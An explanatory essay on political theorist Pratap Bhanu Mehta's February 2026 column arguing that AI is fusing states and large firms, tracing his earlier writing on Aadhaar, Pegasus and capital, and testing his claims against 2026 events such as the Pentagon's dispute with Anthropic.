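# Pratap Bhanu Mehta on AI, concentrated power and democracy

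## Who Pratap Bhanu Mehta is and the ideas he draws on

Pratap Bhanu Mehta is an Indian political theorist who writes about democracy, inequality and constitutional law. He has headed the Centre for Policy Research, a think tank in New Delhi, and Ashoka University, a private university outside the city. He is also a contributing editor and columnist at The Indian Express, a national English-language newspaper. His fullest statement on artificial intelligence is his column *As we contemplate possibilities of AI, it is wreaking enduring transformations* (21 February 2026), in which he considers whether AI is drawing large firms and states into an alliance that strengthens both against citizens.

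The column is short, and Mehta does not explain his assumptions. Some come from his own work on why India's elected state so often fails to answer to Indians. The rest come from twentieth-century social theory, chiefly Karl Polanyi on markets, Friedrich Hayek on prices, and the idea that a firm's ability to leave a country gives it power over that country's government.

### Career

Mehta studied philosophy, politics and economics at St John's College, Oxford, and then earned a doctorate in politics at Princeton, according to the college's *Professor Pratap Mehta*, which lists him under 1985. He went on to teach government and social studies at Harvard, and philosophy, law and governance at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, according to the Infosys Prize's *Dr. Pratap Bhanu Mehta*. The Carnegie Council's *Pratap Bhanu Mehta*, a biographical note from his time at Jawaharlal Nehru University,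 already describes him as a regular columnist for three of India's largest newspapers.

He was later president and chief executive of the Centre for Policy Research, until June 2017. He has also worked for the state he criticises. According to St John's College, he was convenor of the Prime Minister's Knowledge Commission, an advisory body, and sat on the National Security Advisory Board.

Ashoka appointed him vice-chancellor, the person who runs an Indian university, from 1 July 2017, as NDTV reported in *Pratap Bhanu Mehta Appointed Vice Chancellor For Ashoka University*. Two months earlier, he had told Sahil Makkar of Business Standard that he would keep writing in the new job. He stepped down in July 2019 and stayed on as a professor. In his letter to students, he wrote that he wanted to "return to a more full-time academic life". Unnamed university sources told The Wire, an Indian news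 site, that the trustees were unhappy with his newspaper pieces and that he gave up the vice-chancellorship rather than stop writing them. Both accounts could be true.

### The resignation of March 2021

The second departure is better documented because Mehta explained his reasons in a letter that became public. NDTV dates the resignation to Monday 15 March 2021, while other outlets say Tuesday. The Wire printed the full letter in *My Association With Ashoka Considered a Political Liability*. Mehta wrote that a meeting with the university's founders had made it "abundantly clear" that his association with Ashoka "may be considered a political liability". He said his public writing in support of a politics that tries to honour the constitutional values of freedom and equal respect "is perceived to carry risks for the university". He resigned with immediate effect, offered to finish teaching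 his one class informally, and added that a liberal university needs a liberal political and social setting to flourish.

Arvind Subramanian, an economist and former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, then also resigned from Ashoka, saying the university could no longer protect academic freedom. About 90 faculty members declared their solidarity with Mehta and called for his reinstatement.

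The university's leaders gave a different account. The vice-chancellor, Malabika Sarkar, told students that the trustees had not asked Mehta to leave and that she would ask him to reconsider, Scroll.in reported. On 21 March he declined, writing to students that the underlying circumstances would not change for the foreseeable future. In a separate letter to the faculty, he wrote that colleagues in public universities had lived with illiberal politics for some time and that the problem was now "coming home". In *Joint Statement*, issued the same day, Mukherjee, Sarkar and colleagues, together with Mehta and Subramanian, acknowledged "some lapses in institutional processes" but did not specify them. The chancellor and the chairman of the trustees also wrote their own letters insisting that the founders had never interfered, according to ThePrint's *There have been lapses, says Ashoka University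 in joint statement*.

These accounts conflict less than they first seem to. Mehta wrote that he had inferred from the meeting that the people who fund and govern a private institution had come to see a critic of the government as a risk. He did not write that anyone had dismissed him, or that any official had asked for his removal. Even if Sarkar is right that nobody asked Mehta to go, Mehta could still be right about what the meeting meant. The joint statement's admission of lapses somewhat supports Mehta's account, though it is too vague to settle much.

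His later worry about private wealth accommodating state power may well reflect his experience at Ashoka, but he does not mention the university in the February 2026 column, and he had been writing about the Indian state's failures of accountability since at least 2003.

After leaving Ashoka, he returned to Princeton as a visiting professor and kept a senior fellowship at the Centre for Policy Research. Newslaundry's *Pratap Bhanu Mehta resigns as professor at Ashoka University* (2021) called him the Indian Express's contributing editor when he resigned, and he still used that title when he signed the AI column five years later.

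### Why elections do not make a state answerable

Mehta's best-known book is *The Burden of Democracy*, a long essay that Penguin published in 2003. According to the Centre for Policy Research's summary, Mehta argues that India took a bold gamble in giving democracy to a population that was largely illiterate and without property. He says politics has since opened real opportunities for people to take part in public life, but persistent social inequality and a mistaken view of what the state is for and how it should be organised have held democracy back. Mehta thinks self-respect is the deepest thing people want from democracy, and he argues that inequality and a crisis of accountability have together kept citizens from acting collectively to get it.

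Mehta's 2003 book treats Indian democracy as genuine. Patil's *Electoral democracy and its disenchantment*, a university course module, stresses the book's argument that elections greatly unsettled Indian society. They politicised every area of organised life, and the need to build majorities brought new groups into politics and weakened inherited authority. Mehta therefore asks why a system so good at disturbing the powerful is so poor at getting the state to do its job.

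He returned to it in an article, *State and Democracy in India* (2012), which starts from the idea that representative government is not always responsive. Winning an election authorises a government, but it does not ensure that the government will respond to the people who voted or that they will regard what it does as legitimate. A voter may help to throw out a ruling party and still be unable to get an official to correct a mistake on her ration card. Mehta attributes these problems to the structure of the state and to inherited social inequality, which makes it hard for citizens to agree on what would count as legitimate.

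In *India*, an essay for general readers on why Indians avoid talking about inequality, Mehta (2012) describes poor citizens who for decades after independence were too vulnerable to resist the existing order. Parties and officials could draw them into clientelism, in which patrons give favours in return for political support. Survival came first, and corruption was often their only way to get some relief, so they ended up taking part in the system that kept them down. Social distance made things worse, because people who barely recognise one another as members of the same society have little trust in one another and so seldom act together.

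In that essay, Mehta also borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's observation that societies tend to silence demands for justice by appealing to necessity. People seldom defend a gross inequality as fair, but instead call it unavoidable for the sake of efficiency or stability, and then weaken their commitment to equality accordingly. On this view, we should examine what is being treated as necessary and who decided that it was. The same test applies to any claim that a country must concentrate money, data or computing power in a few hands because its rivals are doing so, which makes it useful for reading Mehta's later columns.

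Mehta does not treat the state as the obvious remedy either. He reports at length the complaint that talk of equality was used for decades to justify controls, subsidies and patronage that held the economy back. He grants that growth may be the best chance of loosening fixed hierarchies, but insists that it brings inequalities of its own. He is therefore wary both of officials who hand out favours and of wealth that nobody can call to account, which explains why an alliance between the two would trouble him more than either alone. In the AI column he objects to techno-nationalism, the policy of treating control of key technologies as a source of national power and backing domestic firms to secure it. One of his objections is that it "does not begin to address inequalities of power".

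### Polanyi and embedded markets

Karl Polanyi was a Hungarian economic historian whose main book, *The Great Transformation*, came out in 1944. He held that for most of history markets were embedded in society rather than part of a separate economy. People produced and traded as members of families, villages and religious communities, on terms set by custom and obligation. States built the self-regulating market, in which prices alone determine who gets what, and they often did so harshly, by turning land and labour into things that people could freely buy and sell. When the results became unbearable, people pushed back through measures such as factory laws and trade unions, and Polanyi thought this reaction was more spontaneous than the creation of the market.

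A neighbourhood grocer trades in an embedded market when he lets a family run up a bill until payday, which a supermarket checkout would not do. He sells rice for money like anyone else, but he knows the family, and his neighbours would think badly of him if he turned the family away in a hard month.

Mehta uses Polanyi's idea of embeddedness loosely. He credits Polanyi with the suggestion that states became embedded in markets, whereas Polanyi contrasted an economy embedded in social relations with social relations embedded in the economy. The adaptation is fair enough, because the question in both cases is which side sets the terms for the other. Mehta applies that question to governments and owners of capital.

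### Hayek and prices

The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek argued in a 1945 article, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among many people. One farmer knows the state of one field, one lorry driver knows which road is closed, and no central office could collect all of this before it went out of date. Hayek said nobody has to collect it, because prices convey the part that matters.

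If heavy rain ruins part of the onion crop, the price of onions goes up. A cook three states away uses fewer, and a trader sends a lorry of onions from a district with a good harvest. Neither needs to know about the rain. Hayek distrusted central planning partly because a planner would have to know everything these people know between them, and could not.

The example assumes that the onion seller knows very little about any one customer and charges everybody the same. A seller who could predict what each person would pay might charge each a different price, which would then reflect what the seller had learned about the buyer. Mehta's interest in Hayek begins with the thought that companies holding enough data could do on a large scale what Hayek said no planner could.

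### Exit

The word comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguished two ways people can respond when an organisation lets them down. They can complain, which Hirschman called voice, or leave. A customer who gets a bad haircut can tell the barber or find a different barber.

In Mehta's column, "exit" means a firm's power to move its business to another country. If the government proposes a higher tax on a clothing company that runs its sewing machines in a rented shed, or the workers ask for higher pay, the owner can mention that the company could rent a shed in a neighbouring country instead. The owner may never move, but the threat works as long as moving is cheap enough to make it credible. A company that has built a steelworks is in a much weaker position because it cannot take the furnace with it.

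Money moves more easily than either. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how Western governments borrow at rates set by the bond market, and how politicians who displease investors face capital flight and pressure on the currency. This is also exit, but by lenders and shareholders, who can sell in an afternoon. This matters for any argument that exit is weakening, because investors may remain free to leave a country even when a company's buildings are stuck there.

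Whether exit is good depends on the government it restrains. It can restrain a ruler who seizes property or changes the law on a whim, but also an elected government that wants to raise the minimum wage. Very few people have this power. The poor citizens in Mehta's 2012 essay could not threaten to take their business elsewhere, and their voice was weak for the reasons he gives there. So if firms lose the power to leave, citizens do not automatically gain the influence that firms lose.

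### What a newspaper column can establish

A jury chaired by the economist Amartya Sen awarded Mehta the Infosys Prize in 2011. In its citation, included in the Infosys Prize's *Pratap Bhanu Mehta*, the jury praised his research for inspiring new work in political science and theory. It separately praised his "non-academic writing as a columnist" for catching the mood of the moment and encouraging citizens "to ask the right questions".

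A column is a short argument for general readers, with no footnotes and usually no data. Mehta's column on AI is roughly a thousand words long. He names Polanyi and Hayek without citing a book by either, and gives no figures for investment, market share or surveillance. Near the end, he concedes that his interpretation "certainly overstates the coherence of the transformation", a point that a journal referee would have asked him to discuss at length.

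A column like this is good evidence of what Mehta thought when he wrote it and how he reasoned. The headline is weaker evidence, since newspaper editors usually write it. His claims about the world would have to be checked against other sources. For instance, he writes that big capital "is happy to align with authoritarianism" but gives no example of a company doing so.

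## His columns on data, technology companies and knowledge before February 2026

Mehta was writing about data and the state almost nine years before his column on AI. In May 2017 he attacked the Supreme Court over its handling of Aadhaar, India's national identity system, and in July 2021 he wrote about Pegasus, a spyware program. In October 2025 he wrote about how countries come to produce knowledge. None of the three columns is about AI. The first two are largely about whether India's institutions can still check the people who run the state, a problem he had worked on since *The Burden of Democracy*.

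### Aadhaar and the Supreme Court's delay

Aadhaar gives each resident of India a 12-digit number and links it to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. In January 2009, the government set up the authority that runs it, mainly to issue every resident a unique identity, according to Khera's *Aadhaar* (2019). When someone collects subsidised grain, the shop can check their fingerprint against the central database, which returns a yes or no.

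Enrolment in Aadhaar was voluntary until 2016, when Parliament passed a law giving the scheme a legal basis, according to Satpathy (2017), in *The Aadhaar*. Tathagata Satpathy, a member of parliament, fiercely opposed the scheme. He complained that the government had passed the law as a "money bill", which the upper house cannot block, and was pushing Aadhaar far beyond its original purpose. By January 2017 the government said that more than 99 per cent of adults had enrolled.

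Opponents of Aadhaar had argued in the Supreme Court that it violated a right to privacy. On 2 May 2017 the Attorney General, the government's chief lawyer, told the judges that citizens have no absolute right over their own bodies. Four days later The Indian Express published Mehta's column "Supreme Test".

In the passage Satpathy quotes, Mehta accuses the court of "mendacious evasions on the issue of privacy rights" and says it has damaged its own credibility. He notes that the court had found time to take over the board that runs Indian cricket, yet claimed to have had no time since October 2015 for hearings on Aadhaar and privacy. He calls this "frankly scandalous".

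Mehta is criticizing the court here. The passage does not show whether he thought Aadhaar itself was unconstitutional, or whether he shared Satpathy's view that the scheme was "evil" and should end. Satpathy also describes Aadhaar's main backers as leaders of the information technology business and senior bureaucrats. That description is closer to Mehta's 2026 argument about states and large firms than anything in the lines Satpathy took from him.

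A slow court matters because the government can keep building the system while the judges wait. Each month, more people use their Aadhaar number to file taxes or draw a subsidy, which makes it harder for any court to order the government to dismantle the system. Later that year, *Aadhaar After Privacy* (Khosla and Padmanabhan, 2017) described a "frenetic" official effort to link Aadhaar to welfare programmes and other identity numbers before the court could rule on the scheme, so that the judges would face something close to a fait accompli.

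The court ruled soon after Mehta's column, though nothing suggests that the column was the cause. Nine judges held unanimously on 24 August 2017 that the Constitution protects a right to privacy, Mainstream Weekly reported. They left Aadhaar itself to a later hearing. Five judges decided that case on 26 September 2018 in a 1,448-page judgment, according to Global Voices' *Despite proven flaws, India's biometric ID scheme was upheld* (2018). The lead petition dated from 2012, about six years earlier.

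The Supreme Court of India upheld Aadhaar by four votes to one but narrowed it. The court recorded in its judgment that opponents thought the scheme had a tendency "to create a totalitarian state". The majority held that the system had enough safeguards and would be difficult to use for surveillance, according to Privacy International's *Initial analysis of Indian Supreme Court decision on Aadhaar*. They also urged the government to bring in a strong data protection law, and ruled that nobody should need Aadhaar to get a SIM card or open a bank account.

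The majority also struck down section 57 of the Aadhaar law, which had given private companies one way to use the state database. The Leaflet's *#AadhaarVerdict*, a critic's account, objects that by keeping the link between Aadhaar and the income tax number, the judges brought bank account holders back into the system anyway.

Mehta's view of the two judgments is unknown. No column by him on either has been found, though he was publishing regularly in both years and may well have written about them.

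The government had a serious case for Aadhaar. Officials had long claimed it would cut corruption in welfare, because a middleman cannot easily collect grain or cooking gas in the name of an invented person if the shop checks fingerprints. The Supreme Court accepted much of this argument. Singh (2019), in *Aadhaar and data privacy*, explains that the court thought the government was justified in restricting individual privacy to deliver welfare openly and without corruption. Singh adds that the poor bear a disproportionate share of the burden of proving who they are.

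ThePrint's *God please save India from our upper class Aadhaarophobics* (2018) is a lively defence of Aadhaar, which the Aadhaar authority republished on its own site. The article reports that more than 100 million poor people had cooking gas connections linked to Aadhaar, and that 750 billion rupees had reached poor people's linked bank accounts. It calls the lack of an identity the greatest curse in a poor Indian's life, because without one she has to go to somebody else each time she needs something from the government.

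This should carry some weight with Mehta, who had described how poor Indians depend on patrons for what the state owes them. But the figures measure only how much money the system carried, not how much fraud it prevented or how many people it wrongly turned away. They also don't answer Mehta's complaint of May 2017, since a scheme that works well can still deserve a prompt hearing in court.

### Pegasus and the suspicion of secret surveillance

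People enrolled in Aadhaar knew that the government held their fingerprints, but Pegasus can take over a phone without its owner noticing. The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus and says it sells the program only to official law enforcement agencies.

Indians had known of the danger since 2019, when WhatsApp warned several journalists that someone had tried to install Pegasus on their phones through the messaging app. A former home secretary, once the top official in the interior ministry, told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) that Pegasus was "available and used" in India, according to CPJ's *Lawyer Apar Gupta* (2021). In November 2019 a minister acknowledged in Parliament that the spyware had affected some Indians' devices, as the Supreme Court of India (2021) noted in an order.

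On 18 July 2021, a group of about 17 news organisations published the results of a long investigation. They had a leaked list of possible targets that included some 300 Indian telephone numbers. According to the International Bar Association's *Pegasus project*, the owners included opposition politicians, journalists, diplomats and a sitting Supreme Court judge. A number on the list meant that somebody may have been interested in the phone, but it did not prove that anyone had hacked it.

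Mehta's column appeared three days later, under the online title *What the Pegasus scandal means for Indian democracy* (2021). He begins by rejecting the common claim that privacy matters only to those with something to hide. Privacy, he writes, means having a space "where our thoughts and being are not the instrument of someone else's purposes". He wants people to treat surveillance as a moral affront because dignity and agency depend on privacy.

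He adds that Pegasus also leaves everyone in contact with the phone's owner helpless. If a ministry clerk calls a reporter about a corrupt contract, whoever is spying on the reporter's phone learns the clerk's name without hacking the clerk's phone, which may deter other clerks from calling.

Mehta's account of privacy applies to anyone who watches people, including companies. A shopping site that studies a customer to learn what it can persuade her to buy is also using her for its own purposes. In 2021, however, he was writing about state surveillance, and he did not argue until 2026 that consumer services and state surveillance were converging.

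He soon turned from privacy to institutions, and again to the Supreme Court. A woman on the court's staff had accused a former Chief Justice, Ranjan Gogoi, of sexual harassment, and her number and her family's were reportedly on the list. Shoaib Daniyal of Scroll.in wrote at the time that the numbers had been selected within days of her accusation. Mehta thought the court had already handled her complaint in an "extraordinarily sordid way". If spyware was also suspected in the case, he argued, people would have to wonder whether secret surveillance had affected the court's proceedings. He called this a serious charge that nobody should make lightly, and said the suspicion therefore had to be dispelled as emphatically as possible.

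This goes further than his 2017 complaint that the judges were dodging a case they could have heard whenever they chose. By 2021 he feared that the court itself might be compromised, in which case citizens could not rely on it even if it heard their cases promptly.

The rest of the argument is available in a summary by an exam-coaching site, The IAS Hub's *The shadow of Pegasus* (2021). The summary does not name Mehta, but one of its sentences matches his column word for word. It extends the worry to the Election Commission and to politicians of every party. According to the summary, the main companies selling surveillance tools are in democracies such as Israel and the United Kingdom, more than in China.

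India's use of such sellers also reflects badly on India. If the state is so short of skill that private foreign contractors can operate freely, it probably cannot protect itself. The summary ends with the Greek hero Bellerophon's fall from the winged horse Pegasus, an image of what will probably happen to democracy without institutions people can trust.

A technology company already played a small part in 2021. It sold a tool, and its presence was a symptom of a weak state. The point about contractors shows an early concern with technological sovereignty, a country's ability to build or control the technology it depends on. That concern can be consistent with Mehta's attack on techno-nationalism in 2026, since he could want a state that is able to secure its own phones and still object to public backing for a few large domestic firms.

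Ministers worded their answers to the Pegasus reports carefully, and Business Standard found a gap in each. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the information technology minister, told Parliament that with India's laws and institutions "any form of illegal surveillance is not possible", which left room for surveillance that the government considered legal. A junior defence minister said that the defence ministry had done no business with NSO, but another state agency could have. In court, the government's lawyer cited national security and said that the government could not let terrorists know which software it used.

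That last argument has some merit, since police who publish their methods will catch fewer people. But it does not explain why the government could not have told a judge in private. On 27 October 2021 the Supreme Court, whose credibility Mehta had questioned, ordered what CPJ reported as a "thorough inquiry" into the matter.

### Knowledge, and then capital

Mehta's column of 18 October 2025, "Lessons from a Nobel laureate", used the work of the economic historian Joel Mokyr to ask what India would need to become a "knowledge power", according to another coaching site's summary, Vision IAS's *PB Mehta writes* (2025). Mokyr had just won a share of the Nobel prize in economics for work on why some societies keep innovating.

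Mokyr separates knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. A dairy farmer may know that boiled milk keeps longer, while a biologist knows that heat kills the bacteria that spoil it. If the two talk, they can work out a gentler heat that preserves the milk without ruining the taste, and the farmer's results may raise new questions for the biologist. Mokyr thinks innovation lasts only where this exchange continues.

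Mehta argues in the column that the exchange breaks down in India. In his view, science and engineering are too far apart, as are discovery and its application, and institutions do not match talented people to the right work or reward them for it. The summary treats this as an argument against the belief that a government can switch on innovation by adjusting incentives. PWOnlyIAS's *Lessons From a Nobel Laureate* (2025) gives the same reading, in which culture and institutions matter alongside markets. Mehta's one hopeful point is that India's political pluralism and intellectual diversity are an advantage.

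Mokyr doubts that states are good at fostering innovation, and the column cites China as a counterexample. Vision IAS's summary does not make clear whether the example is Mokyr's own concession or Mehta's objection to him. Either way, Mehta is still interested in institutions, as he was in 2017 and 2021, but now he wants them to help people discover things as well as to restrain the government. The summary does not mention AI.

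The 2021 and 2025 columns say little about China, and neither takes a view on technological rivalry between China and the United States. No column by Mehta from before February 2026 has been found on Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump, or on generative AI, which produces text and images, and its effects on education and judgment. The Indian Express's 2023 column on pausing AI is by Vikram Mehta. The aggregator QOSHE lists "Take a bow, AI", from October 2025, under Pratap Bhanu Mehta's name, but this may be wrong, because the same list also credits him with a piece whose headline names Yogendra Yadav as its writer and with several of the Indian Express's unsigned editorials.

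In August 2025 Mehta published "Can Indian capital step up when it is needed the most?", and on 14 January 2026, less than six weeks before he wrote about AI, he published "Equality is not the enemy of growth – oligarchy is". The headlines alone cannot establish what he argued, but they show that he was writing about the owners of capital, who had been marginal in his columns on Aadhaar and Pegasus.

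## The February 2026 column: how AI may bind states and large firms together

Mehta's column of 21 February 2026 is about state-capital relations, or how governments and large owners of capital depend on, constrain and help each other. He comes to AI through the older question of why so many countries turned against globalisation after decades of opening their borders to trade and investment.

### Two explanations of the backlash

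The familiar explanation is that globalisation made countries richer overall, but governments never compensated the people who lost out. Factory jobs disappeared, wages stagnated, inequality rose and many people feared for their culture. If this explanation is right, the remedy is a stronger welfare state, and governments and capital can go on dealing with each other much as before.

Mehta also offers a second explanation, which he calls "more conspiratorial". He points out that inequality and cultural resentment are old features of capitalism, so he looks for a change in the interests of capital. On this account, technological change "culminating in artificial intelligence" has made the open global economy less attractive to large firms, which now need to align more closely with states. He thinks the two explanations probably compete.

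He does not say why they must. Laid-off workers could supply the votes for tariffs while large firms shape the policies that follow. The second explanation also conflicts with the dates. Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans first elected Donald Trump in 2016, six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and well before companies began building data centres on today's scale, so AI cannot have started the backlash. It might help to explain why large firms have since accepted economic nationalism, which is a narrower claim and easier to defend.

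A third explanation fits many of the same facts. Perez (2024) argues that populism and the rise of giant monopolies are both typical of the midpoint of a technological revolution. New technologies displace old ones, and the resentment of people harmed by the change fuels populism. In this account, monopolies and populists appear at the same time without any alliance between them, so the timing is weak evidence for Mehta's explanation.

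### Land, chips and electricity

Mehta's first mechanism starts with manufacturers, which used to move work to wherever wages were lower, split production among several countries, and keep governments and workers in line by threatening to leave. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable current systems, needs a great deal of computing power, advanced chips, electricity and scarce specialists. Mehta compares the firms that build it to the infrastructure monopolies of the early twentieth century. The AI firms' data centres, chip plants and energy supplies "are not footloose assets", and they bind a firm to one country's laws.

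Suppose a cloud company, which rents out computing power, wants to build a data centre on farmland outside a city. It needs the government to rezone the land and the grid operator to run a high-voltage line to the site. Before it builds, it can still make three governments compete to offer the best tax break. Once it has installed the chips, it can hardly threaten to move. It then needs the government's goodwill to keep its electricity supply, while the government relies on the company's taxes and may keep its own records on the company's machines.

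So the threat of exit weakens only after the company has spent the money. The economist Raymond Vernon called this an "obsolescing bargain" in 1971, with mines and oilfields in mind. But the company can still choose where to build its next data centre, and it may avoid a country whose government imposed harsher terms on the first. Mehta's claim that exit "ceases to be an effective disciplining mechanism" is too strong for a business that is always planning another site.

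The size of these projects supports his argument. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Very few companies can build at that scale, and none can do it without a government's cooperation on land and electricity.

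But neighbours have some leverage over a data centre because it cannot move. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about utility bills and about water and air pollution.

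Mehta's column leaves out these voters because it treats "the state" as one body. A national government may badly want a data centre that the people living next to it do not. Still, local votes have limits, because a cloud company turned away by one county can try the next. The threat to leave therefore still works on counties, even where it no longer works on countries.

The column's list of leading firms is also odd. Mehta names Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google but omits Anthropic and OpenAI, which build leading models. Of the firms he names, only Google received one of the AI contracts the Pentagon awarded in July 2025. The others went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025).

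Mehta's list better describes companies that own infrastructure. Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to other firms, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Apple fits neither reading well, since contractors assemble most of its phones in Asia, much as in the older manufacturing model that Mehta says is fading. The list omits Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train frontier models.

This error matters because Mehta calls the leading firms "vertically integrated", meaning that each owns several stages of its production. Google comes close, since it designs chips, runs data centres and builds models. Much of the rest of the industry is a chain of separate companies, some in different countries, with different interests and reasons to please or resist a government.

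### Data in exchange for permission

The second mechanism reverses Hayek's account of prices. Mehta writes that in an economy run with AI, "information becomes price". Companies can set a price for each customer, predict what that customer will do and judge the risk in real time. Markets then begin to resemble an administrator allocating goods.

The cloud company from the example might use its new data centre to set car insurance premiums for individual drivers. Its model works best with driving records, card payments and phone locations together, but the company needs legal permission to combine them. The government gives permission and asks in return that the police be able to search the combined records. The police thus gain a surveillance system that nobody set out to build and that the insurer's customers pay for.

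Mehta presents this as a possibility and gives no example. The need for permission may also support those who disagree with him, because a legislature or court that can allow a use of data can also forbid it. India's Supreme Court did something like this to private companies in its 2018 Aadhaar judgment. Whether data is exchanged for permission depends on institutions Mehta had written about for years, but the February column does not mention courts.

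Falling prices complicate the mechanism further. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. If an ability that only the largest firms could afford last year is cheap this year, those firms will not keep it to themselves for long.

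That weakens the case for lasting concentration, but less than it first seems. The newest systems, which are the ones Mehta has in mind, still need enormous data centres. Much surveillance, however, does not need the newest systems. A police force could soon sort through millions of intercepted messages with a cheap model on its own computers, without involving a large firm. The alliance between state and capital would then be weaker, but citizens would be no better off.

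### Control of technology

The third mechanism, Mehta argues, is that governments now compete to control technology, whereas they used to compete for access to markets. They want to control semiconductor supply chains, rare earth minerals, cloud computing and the large models on which other AI products depend. Industrial policy is therefore less about bringing back old factory jobs than it used to be.

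For the cloud company, this might mean an order not to sell its best service to customers in a rival country. The company loses those customers, but in exchange the defence ministry moves its work to the company's data centre, which gives the government a reason to keep the company in business. Because the land, the data and the defence contract all come from the same government, each makes the company more reluctant to quarrel over the other two.

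Mehta finds the pattern clearest in China, where the party-state has long combined political authority with strategic industries. He thinks the United States is moving in the same direction through export controls, semiconductor subsidies and security reviews of technology flows. He sees a similar logic behind these measures, though American officials speak of innovation, competitiveness and resilience.

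Later events support much of this. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public and lets foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Both China and the US now treat AI as something to restrict, though the Chinese draft's limits are light.

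Export controls are weaker evidence that capital and the state have the same interests. These controls stop companies from selling to willing buyers, and the companies may obey only because they have to.

Mehta then says that countries now compete by how far their governments and large firms "can fuse around infrastructure, data, energy, and defence". Epoch AI's comparison of data centres makes that doubtful, because the largest one is American even though Mehta considers the fusion most advanced in China. Epoch AI attributes the gap to chips, since Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia and its best ones are less energy-efficient. American export controls, which Mehta cites as part of his evidence, probably explain some of the gap, but China's close alliance between party and industry has not been enough to close it.

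### How willing are the firms?

The most contentious claim in the column is that large firms like this arrangement. Mehta writes that big capital is "happy with helping states gain social control". He offers two pieces of evidence for his overall thesis and calls both indirect. The first is that nationalism in populist movements has become less a programme for sharing wealth than an "ideological veneer" over cooperation between political and business elites. The second is that the technology industry has lost its libertarian dreams of currencies beyond government control and networks without hierarchy.

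Others had noticed the second change. In *Can democracy survive AI?* (Bremmer, 2025), the political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote that digital technology "was supposed to disperse power" but now enables centralised surveillance and control. However, a company that loses faith in one idea need not adopt its opposite. In *Trump Is Only a Symptom*, the novelist and essayist Rana Dasgupta sees in the technology leaders who stood near Trump at the 2025 inauguration "a rival form of political organization" that may compete with the American state. Mehta could use the same scene to illustrate an alliance between the companies and the state.

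In *State and Capital*, Mehta (2018) described a less comfortable relationship between the state and capital, governed by "many contradictory impulses". Politicians need capital to fight elections, but they also need the public to see them as legitimate. They may want to favour particular businesses when growth requires a level playing field. The 2026 column includes little of this tension, and the year's events suggest that he should have kept more of it.

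Three days after the column appeared, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the dates from a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

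This is close to a direct test of Mehta's claim. Anthropic, which he would surely count as big capital, refused a government's demand and suffered consequences for it. One of the two uses it refused was the surveillance he warns about.

Later events fit Mehta's argument better. Emil Michael, an official, said the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Military users were already working with models from OpenAI and xAI. Michael said the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model, and that its first aim was now to have several.

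Mehta worries about concentrated capital and a strong state together, but in this case concentration among suppliers limited the state's power. The Pentagon was most dependent on a private company when it had one supplier, and competition among suppliers made it easier to punish the one that refused. The government's leverage came from being a very large customer with the legal power to blacklist, and had little to do with land or data centres.

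*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. In deals worth up to $200 million each, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". The military also wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", according to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The records show that the companies cooperated eagerly on defence, but not that any of them agreed to help the government watch its own citizens, which is the part of Mehta's claim that is harder to establish.

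The courts have divided over Anthropic's punishment, which rests on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that one supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin wrote that the government wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor that was open about its restrictions.

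The majority's reasoning has some force, because an army needs to know that its software will work. But it could apply to almost any company that sets conditions. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case. If the ruling stands, Mehta may be right that firms will align with the state but wrong about why, since they would be going along partly out of fear.

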